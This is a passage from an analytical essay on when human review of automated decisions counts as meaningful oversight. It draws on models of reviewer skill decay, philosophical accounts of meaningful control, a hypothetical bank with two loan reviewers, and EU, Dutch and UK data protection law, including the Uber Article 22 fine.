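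Green (2022) reaches a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which compares what 41 human oversight policies from around the world expect of people with research on what people do. He finds that the great majority of this research suggests people cannot reliably perform the functions the policies give them. The policies then do harm by making faulty systems look safe and shifting the blame for errors onto front-line staff. He proposes requiring public agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

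That demand seems right, though the experiments show that people can sometimes do the job. Advanced programmers found more than half of the silent errors, and the bird-watchers improved on a machine. But the experiments also show that being there and having the file does not ensure that a reviewer will catch errors. A test with planted errors is the obvious evidence for an agency to produce.

### How better automation can weaken reviewers

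A good test result may not last. Gan and Gan's model explains how an organisation can lose capacity without anyone being careless. In the model, detection is 99.3 percent while the automated checker works and 21.5 percent when the checker first fails.

In the model, evidence from different sources adds up in units of d′ squared:

d′² = untrained ability + specialist skill + automated checker

In the middle case of their illustration, the values are 0.25, 2.46 and 6.25. With the checker, they sum to 8.96, so d′ is the square root of that, 2.993, and staff detect 91.1 percent of errors with a 5 percent false alarm rate. Without the checker, the 6.25 drops out, d′ is the square root of 2.71, about 1.645, and staff detect 50 percent of errors at the same false alarm rate.

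If the checker alone finds nearly every error, a little more human skill prevents hardly any more while the checker is running. Maintaining that skill also slows the work, because people have to do some of it by hand. An organisation that buys a better checker therefore has a reason to cut back on practice. People then lose skill, and nobody notices until the checker stops working.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
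|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The gap between the organisations narrows during a failure, because the staff start to retrain at once.

The organisation in the table pays for all the harm its missed errors cause and foresees the loss of skill, but it still lets the skill decline because that is cheaper on average. Over the long run, including periods when the checker works and periods when it fails, the organisation misses 8.8 percent of errors with the best checker and 15.0 percent with the weakest. During failures alone, it misses 41.3 percent with the best and 23.0 percent with the weakest. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error causes while the checker is down. An organisation that pays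 for only part of the harm will keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that pays for 30 percent of the harm detects 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 percent for one that pays for all of it.

The mechanism assumes that human skill adds something even while the checker is working, fades without practice and takes time to rebuild. It also assumes that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker is running, and that someone notices when it has stopped. If people need skill to interpret what the checker reports, a better checker could make skill more valuable, and the argument would fail. The argument can also fail when the limit on false alarms is very strict, below about 2.3 percent. The model leaves out automation bias, so the loss it describes would be in addition to any effect of people's tendency to defer to the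 machine.

An organisation can protect itself by tolerating more false alarms during a failure. Raising the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent lifts detection from 21.5 to 50.6 percent in the worst case, with no extra skill. It can also hold skill in reserve. If skill fades by 10 percent per period and new training first helps with the fifth decision after a failure begins, staff need to start with 1/0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 1.37 times, the skill that the job requires. Some industries already have rules to maintain skill. An American airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. These rules require practice but do not measure detection, so the bank would do better to have its staff review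 some files without the model's estimate and score them on how well they detect planted errors.

The closest evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Gan and Gan cite a study of several medical centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma. They did so in 28.4 percent of procedures before the centres introduced AI assistance and 22.4 percent afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

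We would expect this result if doctors had lost skill by relying on the AI, but the study only observed them before and after the AI was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have tried less hard when working without the AI. The percentages are also shares of patients, many of whom had no adenomas, so they do not measure the share of adenomas that doctors missed. Firmer evidence would require introducing the tool at different centres in a random order and testing the doctors repeatedly without it.

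### Time, volume and the cost of checking

Skilled reviewers with good evidence still need time. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that military officers spent as little as twenty seconds approving the output of AI targeting systems, mainly to confirm a single demographic characteristic. Their general skill at detecting errors was irrelevant because they had no time to look for other errors.

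If the loan employee needs ten minutes to review a refusal properly, he can review 42 in a seven-hour day. If the bank issues 200 refusals a day, he can either review about a fifth of them properly or spend about two minutes on each. Suppose he detects 60 percent of the wrong refusals among those he reviews properly. If he chooses which ones to review at random, he catches about 13 percent of all wrong refusals (0.21 × 0.6), so a report that gives only the 60 percent figure would greatly overstate how many he catches.

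Reviewers will do better if something points them to the doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy, working alone, differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the cases from the first system and 29.6 percent from the second. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed that the second system needed about a quarter less human review.

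Sending more cases to a reviewer can make the outcome worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as referrals increase, and compares a system that refers five actions a day with one that refers five hundred. In the model, safety is greatest when the system refers only some of its actions, because a tired reviewer starts to approve important cases without checking them properly. The best number of referrals for real reviewers is unknown.

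When an AI agent works through a long task, the reviewer also has to decide how often to look. Li and colleagues give a simple formula. If each step is right with probability p, provided the earlier steps were right, then L steps in a row are all right with probability p<sup>L</sup>. To keep this above a target τ, a check has to come at least every

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. With steps that are 95 percent reliable and a target of 50 percent, this gives 13 steps. With 99 percent reliability it gives 68, so a more reliable agent needs far fewer checks on a task of the same length. But agents also produce far more work than before. Li and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI generates 75 percent of its new code, which engineers then approve.

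The economist Christian Catalini thinks this imbalance will shape the whole economy. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), he, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. AI is making work cheap to produce, but checking it still takes scarce human time and experience. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for the business school MIT Sloan, that they expect competition to push firms into using work that nobody has properly checked. They also warn against the "tempting shortcut" of having one AI check another.

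Catalini also describes a "missing junior loop". People learn to check work by doing that work themselves, usually in their first jobs, but AI is taking over much of it. Gan and Gan's model covers staff who lose a skill they once had. Training the people Catalini describes, who never acquire the skill, would take much longer than retraining a lender who is out of practice.

The argument is weaker where computers can do the checking. In mathematics, proof assistants have made proofs easier to check as well as to produce, although reading the final statement takes as much work as before. Lending has no equivalent tool. The bank can and should automate the comparison of typed incomes with payslips, but someone who understands lending still has to judge whether a move and a new job were good grounds for turning this applicant down.

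## Competing proposals for where meaningful oversight begins

A person who understands lending may see that the refusal is wrong but have no power to reverse it. Suppose the bank has two reviewers. Marta has the file, the log, the grounds for each refusal and a copy of the model to test them on, and she reliably finds planted errors. But she is not allowed to overturn a refusal and can only write a note. Jonas can overturn any refusal, but he sees only the model's estimate, here 11 percent. Either way, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that a human reviews every decision.

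*Humanwashing* (2026) criticises such assurances because the people who offer them seldom examine what human oversight means. Those who do examine it disagree about when it becomes meaningful, that is, when the reviewer can change a decision on her own informed judgement. Some suggest that this begins when she can detect and stop wrong outcomes, others when she can check the process or reconstruct the reasons for the decision. No single level may suit every case, because the level needed depends on the reviewer's role.

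### Detecting wrong outcomes and stopping them

Organisations have people supervise automated systems mainly to prevent harm, so it seems natural to judge oversight by the harm it prevents. By that standard, a reviewer who stops enough wrong decisions does not need to understand the model. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take reducing risk as the main objective of oversight. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that when the aim is safety, whether a person makes the final decision, supervises the system or only controls where it operates should depend solely on evidence of what works.

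It is hard to say how many errors human reviewers must catch for their oversight to be meaningful. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. If they did not answer a questionnaire, which often went to a mailbox nobody was checking, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found an error rate of 93 percent, and that 44 percent of the fraud allegations were still wrong when a human reviewer was involved. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the reviewers may not have caused all of the improvement. Even if they did, few of the people falsely accused would call this oversight meaningful.

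Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of success: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. A reviewer may be able to take over from a system without being able to do the other two.

Judging a system by its outcomes is hardest when it gets the right answers for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a program that sorts photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but only because most of the wolf photographs have snow in the background. A reviewer who compares each answer with the animal in the picture will find nothing wrong until someone submits a photograph of a husky in the snow. She can correct that answer, but she could not have warned anyone beforehand. If a system decides loan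 applications instead, a mistaken refusal may never be discovered.

### Checking the process

Some decisions come too fast for anyone to check individually. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after launch. Roorda thinks such a weapon can remain under sufficient control without an operator at the moment of attack if the commander followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. The commander would then use the weapon only where it behaves as intended, and would clearly be responsible for the result if he used it elsewhere. Other writers insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

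The process also matters to the people a decision affects. Davidovic points out that human control sometimes serves fairness or consent more than safety. To challenge a parole score, a prisoner may need to know how it works, even if such scores are accurate on average.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require someone to be present at every attack. But they object that a procedure can demand knowledge that nobody has. Before using such a weapon, a general would have to judge its accuracy, its ability to obey the laws of war in that particular place, the risk of enemy tampering, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. A general who signs off on each of these without understanding the weapon has followed the procedure but has very little control. The Dutch student grant checks raise a different problem, because staff could apply those rules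 perfectly and still discriminate.

### Reconstructing the reasons

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes an executive, Herbert, who has the final say over hiring. He rejects a candidate, April, who complains that he did so because of her ethnicity. If Herbert decided alone, investigators can ask him for his reasons and judge him by them, a kind of responsibility philosophers call answerability.

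In a version that Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues, Herbert rejects April on the recommendation of an accredited hiring system that is biased against Black women. A check of the paperwork might find the accreditation in order, but Herbert can't give April an honest answer unless he can find out why the system recommended rejecting her. This is the best argument for requiring reconstruction, because a judgement hardly seems informed if the person making it does not know what it rests on.

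Understanding why a system acted cannot be a general requirement for oversight, though. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a factory robot who sees that it is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision and potentially as effective oversight. The supervisor does not know why the robot moved, and it would be absurd to require her to find out before stopping it.

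Even when there is time, reconstruction may not settle what to do. Kozlovski's main argument is that the balance of reasons does not always favour a single option. Herbert might learn exactly why the system preferred Abigail to April, find nothing wrong with its reasons, and still have equally good reasons to hire April.

### A threshold that depends on the role

The factory supervisor, the general and Herbert have different jobs, which may be why no single threshold fits them all. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what that person should do. They list nine possible roles, and the last column of the table applies the working scale to them.

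| Role | What the person is there to do | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias | A check suited to the kind of error, and power to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | An outcome check good enough to recognise a breakdown, and power to act |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | Reconstruction of reasoning, but no power to change the result |
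| Dignitary | Ensure that the affected person is treated with respect | No check if human contact is enough; otherwise a process check and power to respond to objections |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | At least a process check, with power and time to act on it |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | No check |
| Friction | Slow the system down | No check |
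| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | No check |
| Interface | Help people use the system | No check if the person only passes information on |

Crootof and colleagues say that someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies decisions needs insight into them but not the power to change them. Justification may involve explaining a judgement to the person affected. When people were meaningfully involved in a decision, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021) tells organisations to explain how and why those people reached their judgement. Marta could give a refused applicant that explanation, but Jonas could not.

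Even within the corrective role, people need different kinds of knowledge. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that calculates the risk of a treatment assuming that blood transfusions are available. Its estimate may be wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, even if every recorded figure is correct. To correct the estimate, the doctor needs to know about the refusal, which the software does not take into account.

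Davidovic similarly concludes that the explanation people need depends on why they need it. Users concerned with safety may only need to know when not to trust a system. Someone deciding whether to use it in a new place may need to know about its training data, and a person who will bear responsibility needs enough explanation to form a justified belief.

The problem with this approach is that an organisation can choose a role its reviewer already fills. Crootof and colleagues discuss a collision involving the US Navy destroyer *McCain* in which ten sailors died. The captain had authority over the ship but did not know what its navigation system would do. The system was prone to errors, so he used it in manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. The display showing which station was steering used such small type that neither helmsman noticed the wrong station was in control.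 The Navy blamed the captain, charged him with homicide, and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

A person in this position can serve as a "liability sponge", taking blame that might otherwise fall on the people who designed or bought the system. This role requires no ability to check anything. Crootof and colleagues do not recommend it. They want regulators to make organisations state openly which role they intend the person to play, though they expect few designers to admit that they want a liability sponge.

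A person's role should determine which check she needs, but not whether her work counts as oversight. Someone who slows down a trading system may do a lot of good, but if she cannot change a decision on her own informed judgement, calling her an overseer misleads the people who rely on her.

### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions, so the right check alone is not enough.

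- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a suitable response.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

Verification capacity is only part of epistemic access, since a reviewer may find an error without knowing what to do about it. The other three conditions can be unmet even if she knows everything relevant.

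Causal power requires real options. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option". A reviewer's action is also a pseudo-option when the workplace ignores it, as Marta's notes are if nobody reads them. A very short deadline can also take away causal power, because the chance to intervene may pass before she can act.

Lack of power may affect how knowledgeable people feel. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and less connected to the crash. The study measured what people felt, so it does not show that they would have missed more errors. But Marta might reasonably stop looking hard for mistakes she is not allowed to correct.

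A person can lose self-control through exhaustion or boredom. Sterz and colleagues expect oversight of a fleet of self-driving cars to fail if the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Their example of bad intentions is a racist who supervises university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has power, knowledge and self-control, but his overrides make the results worse.

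Conflicting duties are a more common problem. A manager may have to prevent unfair hiring and also invite only the best candidates, which is difficult if fairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Accountability can also discourage reviewers from correcting errors. A reviewer who has to write a report each time she overrides the system may leave a wrong decision alone because she doubts that she can defend her view. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying and motivating work could encourage better intentions, but accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with bad ones.

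Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions as the conditions of moral responsibility, hence their formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". They also say that effectiveness comes in degrees and explicitly leave open how much is enough. Their account is therefore more useful for diagnosing why oversight fails than for determining the step at which it begins.

### Tracking and tracing

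Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look beyond the individual reviewer. They argue that someone who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop but does not have meaningful control. They propose two necessary conditions for such control.

The first is tracking. A decision-making system, which may include people as well as machines, must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. They take this idea partly from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P only if

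1. P is true;
2. S believes P;
3. if P were false, S would not believe it;
4. if P were true, S would believe it.

Suppose a viewer leaves the Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same players. The viewer returns, sees Federer about to win the old match, switches off and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. Federer does go on to win this year's final, so the belief is true. But the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost, so the viewer does not know it.

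If 95 percent of refusals are right, a reviewer who confirms every one will usually be correct, but he would also think a wrong refusal was right. The bank as a whole tracks the relevant facts only if it would have decided differently had the facts warranted it. If Marta finds a mistyped income and nobody corrects it, her discovery doesn't affect the decision.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. This person need not be the reviewer, but the same person must meet both parts of the condition, understanding the system and recognizing her responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept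 responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has control in this case because each person meets only part of the condition.

Both conditions leave a lot open. Kozlovski asks whether someone only needs to understand how a system usually behaves or needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. The framework is deliberately vague on this point so that people can adapt it to different uses.

People can control a system and still use it to make terrible decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a weapon to be under meaningful human control if it does what the commander wants, even when she knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. By the same standard, a bank that deliberately refuses applicants from an ethnic group could have full control of its model, and those applicants would need protection from the people in control.

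### Approving decisions and overseeing them

Baum and Laux distinguish people who take part in making a decision from people who correct it. They call a person's role constitutive, like a gate, if no decision can be made without her contribution. They call it corrective, like a switch, if the process would run without her but she can stop or change it.

The ten-level scale of automation obscures the difference between approving a decision and vetoing one by placing them at adjacent levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves it, while at level 6 it proceeds unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

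Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a process and intervene when necessary so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. Because this role is corrective, a bank employee who approves every refusal may not be an overseer, even if he takes his work seriously. His approval is one of the steps that need oversight. For example, someone else would need to notice if he confirmed refusals more readily late in the day.

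The employee can also be an overseer, but Baum and Laux warn that combining the roles creates conflicts of interest and makes it harder to keep a critical distance. They suggest having an independent person review the process at another level, and designing the system to show where the employee's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

Conversely, someone who does nothing may be overseeing well. If the letters go out unless a supervisor stops them, she changes nothing by leaving a correct refusal alone. She is still overseeing well if she would have stopped a wrong one. A person can even exercise corrective control without watching individual cases. Nobody can intervene in a car's emergency braking as it happens, but someone can adjust how sensitive the brakes are and revise the setting after seeing the results. The people who set the bank's 8 percent limit could do the same.

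Baum and Laux acknowledge that the distinction depends on where the process ends. If it ends with the refusal letter, and no letter goes out without Jonas's approval, he is a gate. If it ends with the model's recommendation, he is outside the process and can correct it. Either way, he lacks the information to judge the recommendation.

### Oversight divided among several people

Several people can share the work of oversight. Gaube and colleagues separate the task layer, where people and the AI system do the work, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. They divide the oversight layer into three. In real-time oversight, people deal with individual outputs before those outputs do harm. In systemic oversight, they look for patterns and change the system or the way people use it. In compliance oversight, they enforce laws and contracts.

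In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. A clinical safety officer reviews errors across many patients, and a committee can restrict the system to certain patient groups. Someone who finds a risk they cannot handle alone can pass it to another layer.

The bank could divide the checks in a similar way. An employee could compare incomes with payslips before each letter goes out, while the risk department tracks repayments and looks for differences between groups. A specialist could reconstruct the reasoning in disputed cases. Oversight would then depend on whether the bank has each necessary check somewhere and whether the results reach a person who can act on them in time.

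Dividing the work creates new ways to fail. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that responsibility could become diffuse between two formally designated overseers, each of whom might assume the other was dealing with a problem. The person who receives a warning also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and must receive it while intervention is still possible. If the applicant has already lost the flat she wanted to buy when Marta's note arrives, correcting the refusal may not help her much.

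### The two loan reviewers

Marta and Jonas show how much the four thresholds differ.

| Where oversight begins | Marta finds errors but may not overturn | Jonas may overturn but sees only the score |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and stopping wrong outcomes | No, because she cannot stop them | No, because he cannot tell which they are |
| Checking the process | Yes | No |
| Reconstructing the reasons | Yes | No |
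| Depends on the role | She can explain refusals but not correct them | He can halt an obvious breakdown but not correct ordinary errors |

Neither checking the process nor reconstructing the reasons makes sense as the threshold for oversight unless the reviewer also has the power to act. Marta would meet either threshold, yet every wrong refusal she found would still go out. Jonas has the power to stop the letters but no grounds for using it, except that if every estimate one morning were 100 percent, he would probably realise that the system had broken down.

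Asking about the reviewers' roles gives the most informative answer, but it also gives the bank an easy excuse. The bank could say that Marta's job is to explain refusals, that Jonas's is to be accountable for them, and that both do their jobs, even though an applicant whose income was mistyped would have no way to get the mistake corrected.

Neither Marta nor Jonas is morally responsible for the refusal by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, because Marta lacks power and Jonas lacks knowledge. The bank has the same gap as the army, where programmers understand the weapon but commanders are accountable for it.

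Jonas may be partly to blame, however. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot must check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and that designers must make that check possible. If the pilot could have checked and didn't, a later accident may be partly his fault. Jonas should have asked for the file before he agreed to sign refusals. If he asked and the bank said no, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed his job.

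The bank could require Jonas to read Marta's notes before any letter goes out. Together they would have the evidence and the power to act on it, provided Jonas understands the notes well enough. Letting Marta overturn refusals herself would be simpler. She would then be making decisions as well as checking them, so someone else should review a sample of her cases, including refusals she did not overturn.

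## Where the law draws the line

Jonas confirms every refusal at the bank, but European data protection law would probably still treat them as fully automated. Regulators in Europe, the United Kingdom and North America have specified what a reviewer must know, do and be able to change before a decision counts as human. None of them grades reviewers in steps, so the steps of the working scale given here are inferences from the legal texts.

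### Token review under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators treat this as a ban with exceptions. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists three: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented.

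Human review can therefore matter before or after the bank decides. If someone is meaningfully involved beforehand, the decision is not solely automated and the ban does not apply. If the bank instead relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can demand that a person review the decision afterwards.

The first route gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing. Under the European regulators' joint guidelines, however, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" (quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a 2025 consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). According to the ICO's 2019 summary of the European and British guidance, reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, should not routinely apply it, and need the authority and competence to go against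 it.

Jonas has the authority but sees only the 11 percent figure, so he has nothing to weigh it against. Marta can weigh it but lacks the authority. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data, which for a loan means the payslips and the credit report as well as the estimate. That implies step 2 for errors in the data. These passages don't require the reviewer to find out which facts decided the case.

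In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender decided. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. SCHUFA's reading would also have left the applicant unable to get an explanation of the score, because the agency had not formally decided anything and the lender did not know how the agency had reached the score.

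If the bank bought its estimate of 11 percent from such an agency and Jonas nearly always followed it, the agency would have to comply with Article 22. But the judgment's test is how heavily a lender relies on the score, and heavy reliance, like a low override rate, does not show whether anyone can check the score.

Authorities continue to apply the article to credit. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a trade-press report, mentions an Austrian ruling of September 2025 against automated credit scoring indicators. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before site visits. But the article may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal,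 an organisation could decide by automated means alone even if a person could have made the decision.

### Dutch and EU guidance for reviewers

The Dutch authority's draft describes the reviewer, whom it calls the assessor, in much more detail. She should know which factors the algorithm uses, have access to its data, and understand in general terms how it reaches its results. The authority notes that without that understanding, she would have to evaluate the whole case again to weigh the algorithm's answer. It also asks whether she could make the decision without the algorithm. If one person cannot master both the subject and the software, the authority suggests a team in which those who decide about people work with colleagues who know how to evaluate the algorithm.

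The assessor must also be free to consider facts that the algorithm lacks. A misplaced comma can turn an ordinary amount into one that looks like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person has a protected address. In another of the authority's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in later than his colleagues, and the assessor sees that he had a dentist's appointment. If the assessor cannot take such facts into account, the decision could still count as solely automated, according to the draft.

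The assessor needs the power to overrule the result and, where necessary, correct the data. Formal permission may not be enough. The authority describes a manager who sees at once that a monitoring system has linked an alert to the wrong employee but has never been told how to change it. Assessors may also hesitate to overrule a result if their organisation punishes them harshly for mistakes.

This amounts to step 2 with some capacity to decide the case again independently. It falls short of step 3, because a general understanding of the model would not tell Marta whether the missed payment or the change of address decided this case. The draft does suggest that the screen could show which factors produced a risk score. It illustrates the danger of a bad screen with the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian passenger aircraft in 1988 that they believed was approaching.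 The display did not make the aircraft's direction clear or show its speed, so the crew had to compare figures and calculate by hand.

Several of the authority's suggestions would produce evidence about assessors' ability. An organisation can have assessors decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer, then compare the two. It can also mix in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that assessors cannot assume every case is suspicious. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025), the draft also recommends "mystery shopping", in which the organisation feeds in misleading data or results to see whether assessors notice. The draft treats the rate at which assessors reject the algorithm's answer only as a starting point for further investigation, which is about all that rate can support.

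The authority completed the guidelines after the consultation, and the Dutch government announced them that July in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, goes further. Its 2025 paper on human oversight suggests a "presumption of automation by default", under which an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it decided alone. The paper's example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so the presumption is only advice, although its logic is close to the Court's in *SCHUFA*.

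In May 2026 the EDPS turned the paper into a self-assessment, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Its standard for what reviewers must know is closer to step 3 than that of any other European guidance described here. It says staff should receive a plain-language summary of the system's logic or of the reasoning behind each decision they review, and that every decision should be traceable to its grounds. It also says that more than one person should independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, and that staff with supervisory authority should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault.

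The checklist also suggests that institutions set targets for error detection, periodically test staff without the system's support, and regularly insert artificial anomalies, recording how accurately and how fast people respond. They should review a sample of decision logs, for instance 10 percent, that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Whenever the system changes, they should also re-evaluate the oversight, since earlier training may no longer fit.

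An institution that did all this would know a good deal about its reviewers' detection rates. But the checklist sets no minimum rate, and it carries a disclaimer that it is not a formal test of compliance. It also applies to EU institutions, not to the bank.

### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerned decisions that, in the regulators' view, nobody reviewed. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber, whose European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, the CNIL. It covers events between 2018 and 2022.

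*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website, reports that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed them if the low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding of unlawful automated decision-making to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The authority says Uber has since stopped the violations.

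Uber disputes important parts of the Dutch regulator's decision. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that a human reviewed those accounts before any were permanently closed (Toby Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It says it has never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021, it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. The fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4 percent.

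For temporary suspensions, the case confirms only the easiest point, that an organisation needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 if a computer cuts off someone's earnings without a person looking at the decision first. The dispute over permanent deactivations could matter more. If Uber shows that employees reviewed them, a court may have to decide whether those employees saw the trips and the complaints or merely confirmed a rating. If the court found that they had only confirmed the rating, other companies would learn much more about the line between real and token review than they can from the fine.

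Drivers also need to know that they can ask for a person. PPC Land reports that in an April 2026 Dutch survey, almost 40 percent of residents were unaware of this right.

### The United Kingdom

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Article 22A now defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling.

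The consequences of failing the test are milder than in the EU. British organisations may generally automate significant decisions. Article 22B restricts this mainly where the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Otherwise, Article 22C requires safeguards. The organisation must inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British bank whose staff lack the time to review every refusal can therefore call the refusals automated and provide these safeguards instead.

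The Act doesn't define "meaningful". The ICO, the British regulator, does so in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
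- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based

The last two points imply step 2 and come close to step 3, since a reviewer can hardly consider the factors behind a decision without knowing what they were. The draft doesn't specify how precisely she must know them. A list of every factor the model uses might be enough, or she might need to know that the move and the new job took the estimate over the limit.

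The ICO expects the reviewer to apply these criteria every time. Spot checks are not sufficient, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. At the bank with 200 refusals a day, one employee can properly review 42. In the UK, the other 158 would be automated decisions, and their applicants would be entitled to the safeguards. If he instead spent two minutes on each of the 200, the bank might claim that all of them had human involvement, although he would probably catch fewer errors in the files that most needed his attention. Unless the ICO looked closely at what he had done in those two minutes, the bank could avoid having to provide the safeguards even though its review was worse.

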